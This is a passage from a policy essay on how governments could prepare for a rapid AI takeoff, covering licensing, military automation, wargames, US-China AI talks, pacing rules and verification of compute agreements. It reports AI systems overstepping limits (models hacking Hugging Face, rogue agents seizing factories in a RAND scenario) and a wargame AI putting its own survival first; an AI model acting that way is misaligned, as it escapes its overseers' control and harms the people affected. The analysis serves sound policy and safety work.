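Under licensing, companies keep their models but need official approval. Amodei wants an American system like the one for aircraft, in which models must pass tests and audits and the government can block or reverse a release. This would go further than the executive order President Trump signed in June 2026. Licensing would let the state refuse a dangerous model without running the company, and no company could get ahead by skipping the tests. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Licences that cover only releases would leave a more serious gap, because a takeoff could happen entirely with models that a company keeps in-house. A national licence also can't stop people from downloading a foreign model. In the second half of the European exercise, a competitor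 released an open model that was as capable as FlowGPT but had few safeguards, and the officials lost their leverage.

In a national project, the state merges the frontier companies or takes them over. The main argument for this, made by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, is that a company with a superintelligence might be able to control its own government. They suggest bringing AI companies under democratic control before that happens. A national project could also end the race between companies in the same country and make it easier to guard the models. But it would give control of the technology to a president or prime minister and the armed forces, and remove the independent companies that might have acted as a check. Rivals would probably see it as a bid for dominance, which could provoke the sabotage or war that the project was supposed to prevent.

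Licensing looks like the best of these if it covers models in internal use, because it gives the state a veto without giving any politician a superintelligence. But a government can't build a competent licensing agency in a few weeks. An unprepared government would probably have to rely on partnership at first, or seize the companies in a panic.

### Secrecy: protection from thieves and from critics

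As a takeoff approached, a government would want companies to guard their models more closely against theft. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect leading developers to strengthen their cybersecurity and cut off outside access to their best systems, so that competitors can't train on those systems' outputs. But independent researchers use the same access to look for dangerous behaviour. Limiting which employees can work with a model would also leave fewer people able to report problems with it.

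Secrecy would also make promises to other countries harder to believe. At a Canadian workshop that Cass-Beggs and da Mota helped organise, participants imagined a country that agreed to destroy its superintelligence but only pretended to do so and carried on in secret.

Some of this conflict is avoidable. Outside inspectors could examine a model at the developer's guarded site without taking a copy. But officials worried about spies may find it simpler to keep everyone out.

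### Military speed: decisions too fast for people

Suppose a warship's crew needs three minutes to check an alarm and decide whether to fire. If a rival's drones can reach the ship one minute after the crew detects them, the captain has to let an AI system fire without approval or risk losing the ship. The rival's captains have the same problem. Once both navies let software decide, a false alarm on one ship could start a battle before anyone on either side understands what is happening.

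Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to limit the use of AI in key military decisions, such as nuclear launch. They doubt that one country could keep such limits for long if its rivals didn't. Hegseth's order that American forces deploy new models within 30 days of release shows how strong the pressure for speed already is, although forces can adopt a model quickly without letting it decide when to fire.

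Commanders could also delegate decisions to AI without meaning to. A general who signs every order but sees only an AI system's summary of the intelligence has handed over much of the decision. Such delegation could be hard to reverse. Participants at the Canadian workshop feared that after "deep automatization" nobody would remember how to do the work by hand.

### Domestic order: lost jobs and concentrated power

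If AI could do most office work, many people might lose their jobs within a few years. More people would need public support while fewer paid income tax. Economic growth could cover the cost, but only if the government could tax the profits, many of which might go to a foreign AI company. Participants in Canada expected workers to organise around demands such as a universal basic income. They also worried that unrest would come just as AI was making it easier for small groups to carry out cyberattacks or build weapons.

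A rapid takeoff could concentrate power in a company or in the head of government. Anyone who tries to seize power normally needs the help of soldiers, police and civil servants, some of whom may refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove that protection. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that even well-established democracies could restrain a faction that controlled both the armed forces and the most powerful AI.

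One proposed remedy is for rival military powers to control the AI jointly through an international organisation, so that each could threaten to retaliate if another tried to take it over. People in a democracy might be safer if foreign governments shared control of their country's most powerful technology, because nobody at home might be strong enough to resist a takeover. This reasoning is sound, though the conclusion is strange. However, countries that struggle to agree on inspections are unlikely to agree to share a superintelligence.

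### Would dropping regulation help to win the race?

A government in a race would also hear that safety rules would slow it down too much. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk. At a Paris summit in February 2025, for example, Vice President Vance argued that too many rules could destroy the AI industry while it was getting started. A few months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which its supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China, but the ban didn't become law.

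Abiri argues that deregulation can't deliver the lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security that its supporters promise. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. Regulation need not slow innovation, since clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and environmental standards didn't destroy the car industry. Without oversight, AI could also threaten security by spreading disinformation, helping terrorists make biological weapons and eventually escaping human control.

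The argument about security is the strongest, because an accident or a stolen model could do as much harm to the country that dropped its safeguards as to its rival. The other two are weaker in a rapid takeoff. A gap of two percent in test scores can still mean a lag of months, which a takeoff could turn into years. Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, where a delay of a few months rarely matters, but in a takeoff a country might lose its lead in that time.

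Governments should judge safety rules one at a time. Requiring companies to protect their models from theft helps preserve a lead, but delaying every release by a year might lose it. American national security professionals seem less willing to risk a catastrophe for that lead than rhetoric about an AI race suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most respondents to its survey thought the risk of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed what they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, supported the survey.

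### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a day-long workshop in Ottawa on AI and national security. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry.

The organisers built their scenarios for 2030 from three uncertainties. AI progress could stall, level off, continue at a fast pace, accelerate to AGI or go on to superintelligence. People might or might not be able to control the systems, and there could be many leading developers, a few or only one. From the 30 possible combinations, the organisers chose five, mostly extreme ones that they thought governments neglected.

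| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | What participants emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026, but more reliable | Misuse | Wider use of AI would transform national security even without better models |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | Adopting AI too slowly or depending on it too much | AGI would always seem one innovation away |
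| Hypercompetition | Superintelligences under the control of two or more companies or states | War between them | Rivals could misjudge who was ahead and strike first |
| Hyperpower | A superintelligence under the control of one company or state | Permanent tyranny | A rival might use nuclear weapons before the gap grew too wide |
| Rogue ASI | A superintelligence that nobody controls | Human extinction | Events would move faster than leaders could decide |

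Participants discussed hypercompetition between companies and between states in separate groups. The group on companies expected governments to try to nationalise a superintelligence once they understood its importance, and wanted agreements in advance about how that would work. The group on states compared the situation to the Cold War.

They also discussed American and Chinese dominance separately, and reacted very differently to each. Nobody named any benefit of a Chinese superintelligence, and some thought it would mean the end of the world. Some thought an American one might solve every problem, while others replied that many problems persist for lack of political will. But participants considered nuclear war the main danger in the American case too. Several thought a rival might attack because it believed the United States had a superintelligence, whether or not it did.

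The group that discussed a rogue superintelligence considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses. They recognised that this would cause mass starvation, so they focused mainly on preventing anyone from building such a system.

In the closing session, one participant said that the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands. Others asked for as much warning as possible, with agreed measurements and a planned response for each threshold. Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments must prepare for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. They argue that even a five percent chance of this would make it irresponsible to have no plan.

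This conclusion is based on the size of the stakes, because the workshop didn't estimate how likely any scenario was. The organisers also left out scenarios with AGI but no superintelligence, because they expected AGI to lead to superintelligence almost immediately. A government might have to deal with AGI for several years without superintelligence, and the workshop offers little guidance on that.

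### Crisis exercises at RAND

RAND has run many more exercises than CIGI. According to Girven, a member of the RAND team, the team ran nine scenarios 52 times in about a year, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations. A typical exercise lasts two hours. Ten to 16 people play the president's senior security advisers, hear about a crisis and recommend a response. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they have to reconsider their recommendation.

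*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that began in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to stop it from spreading, but they couldn't easily do both. A week later, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack and were taking over factories.

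Participants in every run then wanted a private channel to Beijing, ways to shut down the most vulnerable machines, and backups for essential services. They didn't think the United States had a plan for these measures. They also lacked the means to analyse the AI quickly, and many pointed out that most of the experts worked for private companies.

RAND ran its exercise about China's $200 billion programme six times, and the response participants chose depended largely on what they believed about AGI. Those who feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

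Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten exercises in which 119 participants considered a pandemic that began when someone accidentally released an AI-designed virus. The participants' highest priority was better disease surveillance. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

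### Games based on "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project's games cover a longer period than RAND's. Adler describes one in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people played roles such as the American president, his chief of staff and the AI safety community. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and AI improved at the pace described in *AI 2027*. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined that it wouldn't be evil but would put its own survival before the good of humanity.

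Nineteen leaders from the animal welfare movement played an adapted version in Warsaw in September 2025. *AGI animals wargame* reports that moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly pushed animal welfare aside, and that mass campaigns struggled because governments feared unrest. Other causes that matter in normal times could suffer similarly during a takeoff.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions of a separate game, *Intelligence Rising*, held over four years. They found that races between developers were destabilising and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their countries.

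### What can exercises show?

Exercises are good at exposing gaps in a government's preparations. If experienced officials can't say during an exercise who has the authority to shut down a data centre, they probably wouldn't know in a real crisis either. Exercises can also show which beliefs lead people to recommend different policies, as the one about China's programme did.

These exercises can't show how likely a crisis is, because their designers decide that it happens. The design of the scenario also partly determines some findings. Smith and colleagues' participants wanted better ways to identify an attacker, but their scenario was written so that the government couldn't identify one. RAND's plan to give some future players that ability is a better test, because it could show whether the ability changes what they do. Similarly, about 25 earlier exercises helped shape the *AI 2027* scenario,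 so later games at the same pace are not independent evidence for it.

The choice of players also affects the results. Of the 50 people in the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe, 33 were analysts and only seven were current or former senior officials. Players in a two-hour game don't risk losing an election or a city, so they may be bolder or more cooperative than real leaders. And as Adler admits, a person playing a superintelligence can't think of everything a real one would. A human win in an exercise is therefore weak evidence that humans would win in reality.

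### States without a frontier company

Most governments would feel the effects of a takeoff they couldn't control. They couldn't inspect the leading models without a foreign company's permission or slow a takeoff by regulating companies at home. Their workers could still lose their jobs, and criminals could use the models to attack their hospitals and banks. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* concludes that even Europe knows too little about progress at the frontier and has only limited leverage over the AI supply chain.

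Such a state might hope that a powerful ally would protect it. When someone at the Ottawa workshop asked what would happen if American politics changed, some participants said Canada should hope to be on America's good side when America developed superintelligence. If a close ally has no better plan, countries with fewer ties to Washington are in an even weaker position.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise states outside the leading group to start building international agreements now, even if the AI powers refuse to take part, so that they can join later. In Shamir and colleagues' exercises, the European officials needed other countries' help but found negotiations too slow once the crisis had begun, which supports starting early. Participants in Ottawa also suggested sharing information with allies, watching for early signs of superintelligence and, if China developed it first, forming a coalition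 to press for safe terms of use.

An agreement among states with no frontier companies could settle in advance how inspections would work, and it would give its members more influence than each would have alone, though it couldn't stop a takeoff. Members could also do some things without anyone's permission, such as keeping paper archives and backup systems that would survive an internet shutdown.

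Canada has been slow to act on the workshop's warnings. It published a new AI strategy in June 2026, more than a year after the workshop. *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, an expert forum to which da Mota contributed, describes the strategy as omitting security and military matters.

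## What have governments done so far?

In 2026 the American government found a way to keep powerful AI models off the market, and it started talks with China about AI incidents. Neither country has agreed to limit how fast AI improves. Some of the steps governments have taken would help in a takeoff, because they give officials information about AI that improves AI, or power over it. Others would help in a race, by making a state stronger or a clash with its rival less likely. But most address the more familiar danger that people will misuse a model after its release.

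### The June order and the withdrawn models

The American effort began in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was good enough at hacking to be dangerous. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces President Trump's June executive order to that announcement. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first to beat China.

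Concerns about the race with China almost stopped the order. The White House had invited technology executives to a signing ceremony but, according to Lawfare, cancelled it hours before it was due to start, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. The loudest public objection was that the draft would slow American developers. Trump signed a weaker version twelve days later. It lets companies voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the draft.

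Officials would learn little about a takeoff under either period. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it for its own research and releases it in July. Officials would first see it in April under the draft and in June under the final order, and by then it might already have helped to build its successor.

The tests are also a poor fit for this purpose because they measure skill at hacking, which is at best a rough guide to how much AI research a model can do. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency must develop a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyberattacks. The order gives no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests frontier models.

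*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order has the makings of workable regulation but makes none of it compulsory. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order even forbids mandatory licensing of AI development.

The government soon acted as though it had a licensing system anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, which returned on 1 July (dates from Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Export controls restrict foreigners' access, but Anthropic presumably couldn't block foreigners quickly without blocking everyone. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). The right-leaning foundation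 and the left-leaning Center for American Progress agree that the voluntary review has become a licensing system in practice.

It is encouraging that officials stopped a release within days of deciding to, since Congress can take years to pass a law. But they only ended public access to the models and didn't stop Anthropic's own researchers from using them. If a takeoff had been under way inside Anthropic in June, the withdrawal might have sped it up slightly, because losing customers for three weeks may have freed chips for research.

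Outsiders also can't tell what the rules are. The administration hadn't published the review framework by mid-October, and Lawfare listed unknowns including which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon that year over military use of its models. Without published criteria, outsiders can't rule out that a decision to withdraw a company's models is a punishment.

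### A slowdown rejected and a task force appointed

In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that the day before Trump wrote this, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company had slowed its own development in the past and would do so again.

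Trump's policy is less hands-off than his language suggests. On 29 September the White House issued another executive order alongside an agreement with industry (Nextgov, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The administration still preferred working with companies to regulating them. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the new "Super Intelligence Force".

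The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle rapid AI development, which gives it until 12 February 2027. That is the same month as the earliest of Lifland and colleagues' dates for AI surpassing the best human researchers. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk:

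- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other research that people could use for good or harm
- control of models and accountability for them

The last of these could include AI research automation, but the list doesn't mention it.

In early December, the task force took a more practical step by giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If the auditors can examine models that companies use only in-house, the government could get its first regular source of warning about a takeoff. The audits' usefulness will depend largely on what the auditors can see and publish. Anthropic, for example, redacted important parts of METR's assessment.

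### What is Congress considering?

Congress has passed none of the main proposals. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The proposals have since become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, subject advanced models to testing and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

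| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators based inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Government must approve each advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |
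| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes |

The MONITOR Act would give the administration's improvised licensing a legal basis, making it more predictable, but the licence would cover only releases. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before a company used them in-house as well as before it sold them. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

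Its most unusual provision would let CAISI require a company to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or within limits on the inputs used to develop a model. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No other measure or bill described here deals so directly with a rapid takeoff.

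Limits on growth would be hard to enforce, because CAISI would first have to measure growth. Even METR's long assessment of Anthropic produced only a rough estimate, and a company could easily dispute a limit based on such an estimate. Limits on inputs such as compute would be easier to check, but they would do less to slow a company whose software was improving quickly.

Most of the bill's measures would also not start until 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost at once. If the bill became law in January 2027, the delayed measures would start in July 2028. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow more than twentyfold during those 18 months. Until the evaluators were in place, the secretary would have the power to stop a takeoff but little independent information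 about whether one had begun.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Trump could veto it, but it is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy, and Democrats take control of Congress in January. A poll for Transformer, which published Hashim and colleagues' article, also found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Opponents will probably say that limiting only American companies would help China catch up. They would have a point if Chinese developers kept up their pace, so the bill's chances may depend partly on what the United States can agree with China.

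### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the new channels would achieve. The first talks on AI under Trump took place in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

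The US and Chinese governments published separate accounts of the Washington summit. The White House fact sheet gives more detail on AI, and *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes it at length. China's statement was a single page, which *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) summarises without quoting. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) gives Trump's and China's accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent's additional claim appears in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026).

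| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A way to communicate about AI incidents, and a dialogue on risks and benefits in November |
| Shenzhen, November | Trump: some "joint guardrails" are needed. Bessent: people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |

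"SI" here means all AI, so the channel isn't limited to superintelligence. The two accounts of the September summit agree on the main points, but the accounts of Shenzhen have less in common. Trump gave no details of the guardrails. China's phrase repeats what Xi said beside Trump at the White House in September, so it isn't evidence of a new commitment.

Bessent's claim would matter most if both governments confirmed it, because it would limit how far either side could hand battlefield decisions to AI. However, no written statement released after the talks includes it. By contrast, in November 2024 the White House announced in writing that President Biden and Xi wanted people to keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was narrower, but officials can quote it. The word "involved" is also vague, since it could describe a general who approves a hundred targets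 an hour from an AI system's list and has little control over each decision.

### Are the talks a good sign?

Optimists can point out that in under six months the two governments went from agreeing to talk about AI to setting up a regular dialogue and a channel for emergencies. The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) describes the September summit as the first time the two leaders jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu that the emphasis on contact between working officials suggested an effort to make stability last. Trump had also gone in two months from saying "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" to saying that the two countries needed guardrails together.

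The sceptical case is that neither side gave anything up. The published accounts contain no limit on what either country may build, no inspections and no agreed threshold for slowing development. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents are serious enough for the two countries to use the channel, or what each would tell the other. Trump said in September that leaving AI where it was "is China's position also", so he may have seen the talks as a way to avoid limits. Xi had another reason to keep talking, because he wanted looser controls on chips.

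The talks haven't removed suspicion either. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, and that they expected tighter American restrictions to follow. An offer to talk can intensify an arms race if the other side takes it as weakness.

The channel could still prevent a war. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. If a similar agent broke into a Chinese power company during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officials might assume that the American military had ordered the attack. A quick message from Washington, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might persuade them to wait. This would work better if the two sides had already agreed what to report and practised reporting it.

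A takeoff, however, might not involve any incident to report. If a company handed its research over to AI and everything went as planned, neither government would have to tell the other. The channel therefore prepares the two countries for accidents in a race but does little to slow the race or reveal a takeoff.

People have compared it to the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Relations improved, but the two governments didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. If AI systems take over AI research within the next two years, a similar nine-year gap between opening a channel and agreeing on limits would be much too long.

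### Britain, Europe and China's partners

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has spoken more directly about takeoff, warning on 30 November that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", under which countries would agree that people must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

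The G20 is a sensible place to try because the United States and China both belong to it. Independent checks could also give other governments some of the information they lack about frontier companies. But the compact is only a proposal, and the G20 can't force its members to do anything. It would also need the support of Trump, who opposes "globalist" control of AI, and the negotiations might last well into 2027.

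Britain could act sooner at home, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. In September a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for international agreement makes sense for rules that would drive companies abroad if Britain adopted them alone, but a duty to report dangerous incidents is unlikely to drive them away.

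The European Union has a larger economy than Britain but is also unprepared, according to *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, which RAND and the Centre for Future Generations published in December 2025 and reissued in May 2026. The researchers reviewed about 300 documents and found that Europe did poorly on all three of their criteria: how well its governments can follow frontier AI, how strong its position is in the AI supply chain, and whether its policies are coherent and properly funded. European companies' models were six to 12 months behind the leaders, and Europe hosted only 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. EU strategies were becoming more ambitious but did not amount to a plan for AGI.

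Leaders' ignorance doesn't explain the lack of preparation. In a 2025 speech, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, recalled that officials had once thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. That forecast would have justified an emergency plan.

The study's core review covered only English-language sources, so it may have missed some national plans. There is no accepted standard for being prepared, so "not adequately prepared" is the researchers' judgement, and the United States might well fail the same test. Their evidence stops in November 2025, before AI took over much more of the research at Anthropic. They thought AGI would plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. If it comes sooner, Europe has less time than they assumed, which strengthens their conclusion. Their main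 recommendation is that von der Leyen commission a report on preparing for AGI, modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. That now looks slow, since Draghi's report took about a year.

In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It presented the organisation as a way for countries without frontier companies to share in AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". The organisation may win China friends and customers, which would help it in a long competition for influence. But sharing models does nothing to control a takeoff, and it would make any later agreement to restrict dangerous models harder to enforce.

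When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. Its head, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his team used an open Chinese model instead. A government that saw Washington withdraw two models in June, and OpenAI then limit a third to a few American companies, might also want a model that no foreign official could switch off.

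## Which preparations hold up when the future is uncertain?

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They thought the world might need "the option to buy time", as their letter is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but they didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

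A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a company that slows down alone may fall behind less cautious rivals, so the employees wanted tools that would let every company slow down together.

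These tools are useful only if they are ready before anyone needs them, and building them costs far less than using them. A government that doesn't know how fast AI will develop or how hostile its rivals will be should look first for preparations like these, which help in several futures and do little harm in the others.

### Pacing as an if-then rule

The Institute for Progress (IFP) finds evidence that companies are automating AI research quickly, but less evidence on how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It therefore proposes an if-then rule for pacing. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, making models safer or strengthening society's defences.

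Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its compute for automated research and 40 percent for customers when it crosses a threshold. It might cut research to 20 percent, give another 20 percent to safety and use the remaining 60 percent for customers. Its models would still improve, perhaps faster than models do today, and more people could use them.

IFP gives examples of possible thresholds without endorsing any, such as an AI system finding an efficient attack on a major encryption system, designing a biological weapon that is cheap to make, or causing more than a set amount of harm by acting against its developers' intentions. A threshold could also apply to the speed of AI improvement. This would give earlier warning, because the danger already exists once an AI system has designed a weapon. However, speed is harder to measure.

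IFP proposes five criteria for measures that governments could take now. They should:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse

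Several of IFP's 23 recommendations meet these criteria easily. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI, the office that tests frontier models, at least $84 million a year. Four American companies planned to spend about $650 billion on AI in 2026, or roughly $84 million every 70 minutes. IFP also recommends another $80 million a year to help the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention look for new pathogens in wastewater and in samples from travellers and patients. That would be worthwhile even if no AI system ever helped anyone make a virus.

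IFP also wants laws requiring companies to report serious incidents involving models they use only in-house. California and New York already regulate frontier developers, but neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

### Seeing, steering and adapting

Chan and colleagues recommend three priorities for governments: finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer or constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society for its effects. The group includes academics, OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder.

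Governments could require companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their models are improving. Companies could also report how they divide research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute to run AIs that do research. Economists need those figures to estimate r, which determines whether the software loop accelerates.

IFP wants companies to publish much of the same information voluntarily, and would limit legal duties to matters such as risk management and incidents. A voluntary system protects commercial secrets, but a company has most reason to stay silent when its research is accelerating fastest. Compulsory reports that only the government and approved auditors could read would protect most of the secrets and still provide a warning.

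Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could constrain automated research by setting safety conditions for continuing it, requiring companies to run some of it on networks cut off from the internet, or limiting how fast capabilities grow. Governments could also arrange with data centre operators to pause particular research jobs. Such pauses would be much more precise than the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, which didn't stop research. Chan and colleagues also recommend that countries share information about incidents, practise for an intelligence explosion in war games, and make clear in advance how they would respond to a rival's automated research.

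Preparing society means writing emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI. Some defences take years to build. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. AI could speed up the design of both, but this would help an attacker more than a health service without spare vaccine factories. Chan and colleagues also want courts, legislators and citizens' groups to have AI good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI by the state.

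### What could inspectors check?

No state is likely to slow down for long unless it can check that its rivals are doing the same. The easiest place to start is with compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure what they do, and only a few companies have large numbers of them, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four steps:

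1. Check that each model came from the training run its developer declared.
2. Check that the model, its data and its code meet the agreed rules.
3. Check that the chips in known data centres did nothing else.
4. Check that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large hidden collection of chips.

For the first step, inspectors could rerun a small random sample of the declared work on a secure computer and compare the results. For the third, they could attach devices that record the data passing between chips, or meters that measure the chips' power use. Large training runs tend to use more power than serving customers does, with bigger, coordinated peaks. A cheater might disguise this pattern, but that would probably waste compute. Future chips could also securely record what they run.

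Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence could provide further checks, and would be especially important for finding hidden sites. These methods could start soon, but the technical ones need years of work or a much larger effort, and IFP says barely 50 people worldwide work on them. IFP proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how to use small clusters of chips, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching cheaters.

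Countries without frontier companies could help, because American and Chinese developers both use data centres abroad. IFP reports a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. A government that hosts such a data centre could agree to admit inspectors, which would give it some influence over a technology it doesn't build.

Software research is much harder to check than training. Suppose inspectors rerun a random 1 percent of a data centre's jobs and recognise every forbidden job they rerun. They would have a 99 percent chance of catching a training run of 500 jobs but only a 10 percent chance of catching an experiment of ten. A cheat could also run the experiment outside the inspected data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than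 eight Nvidia H100 chips for about half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

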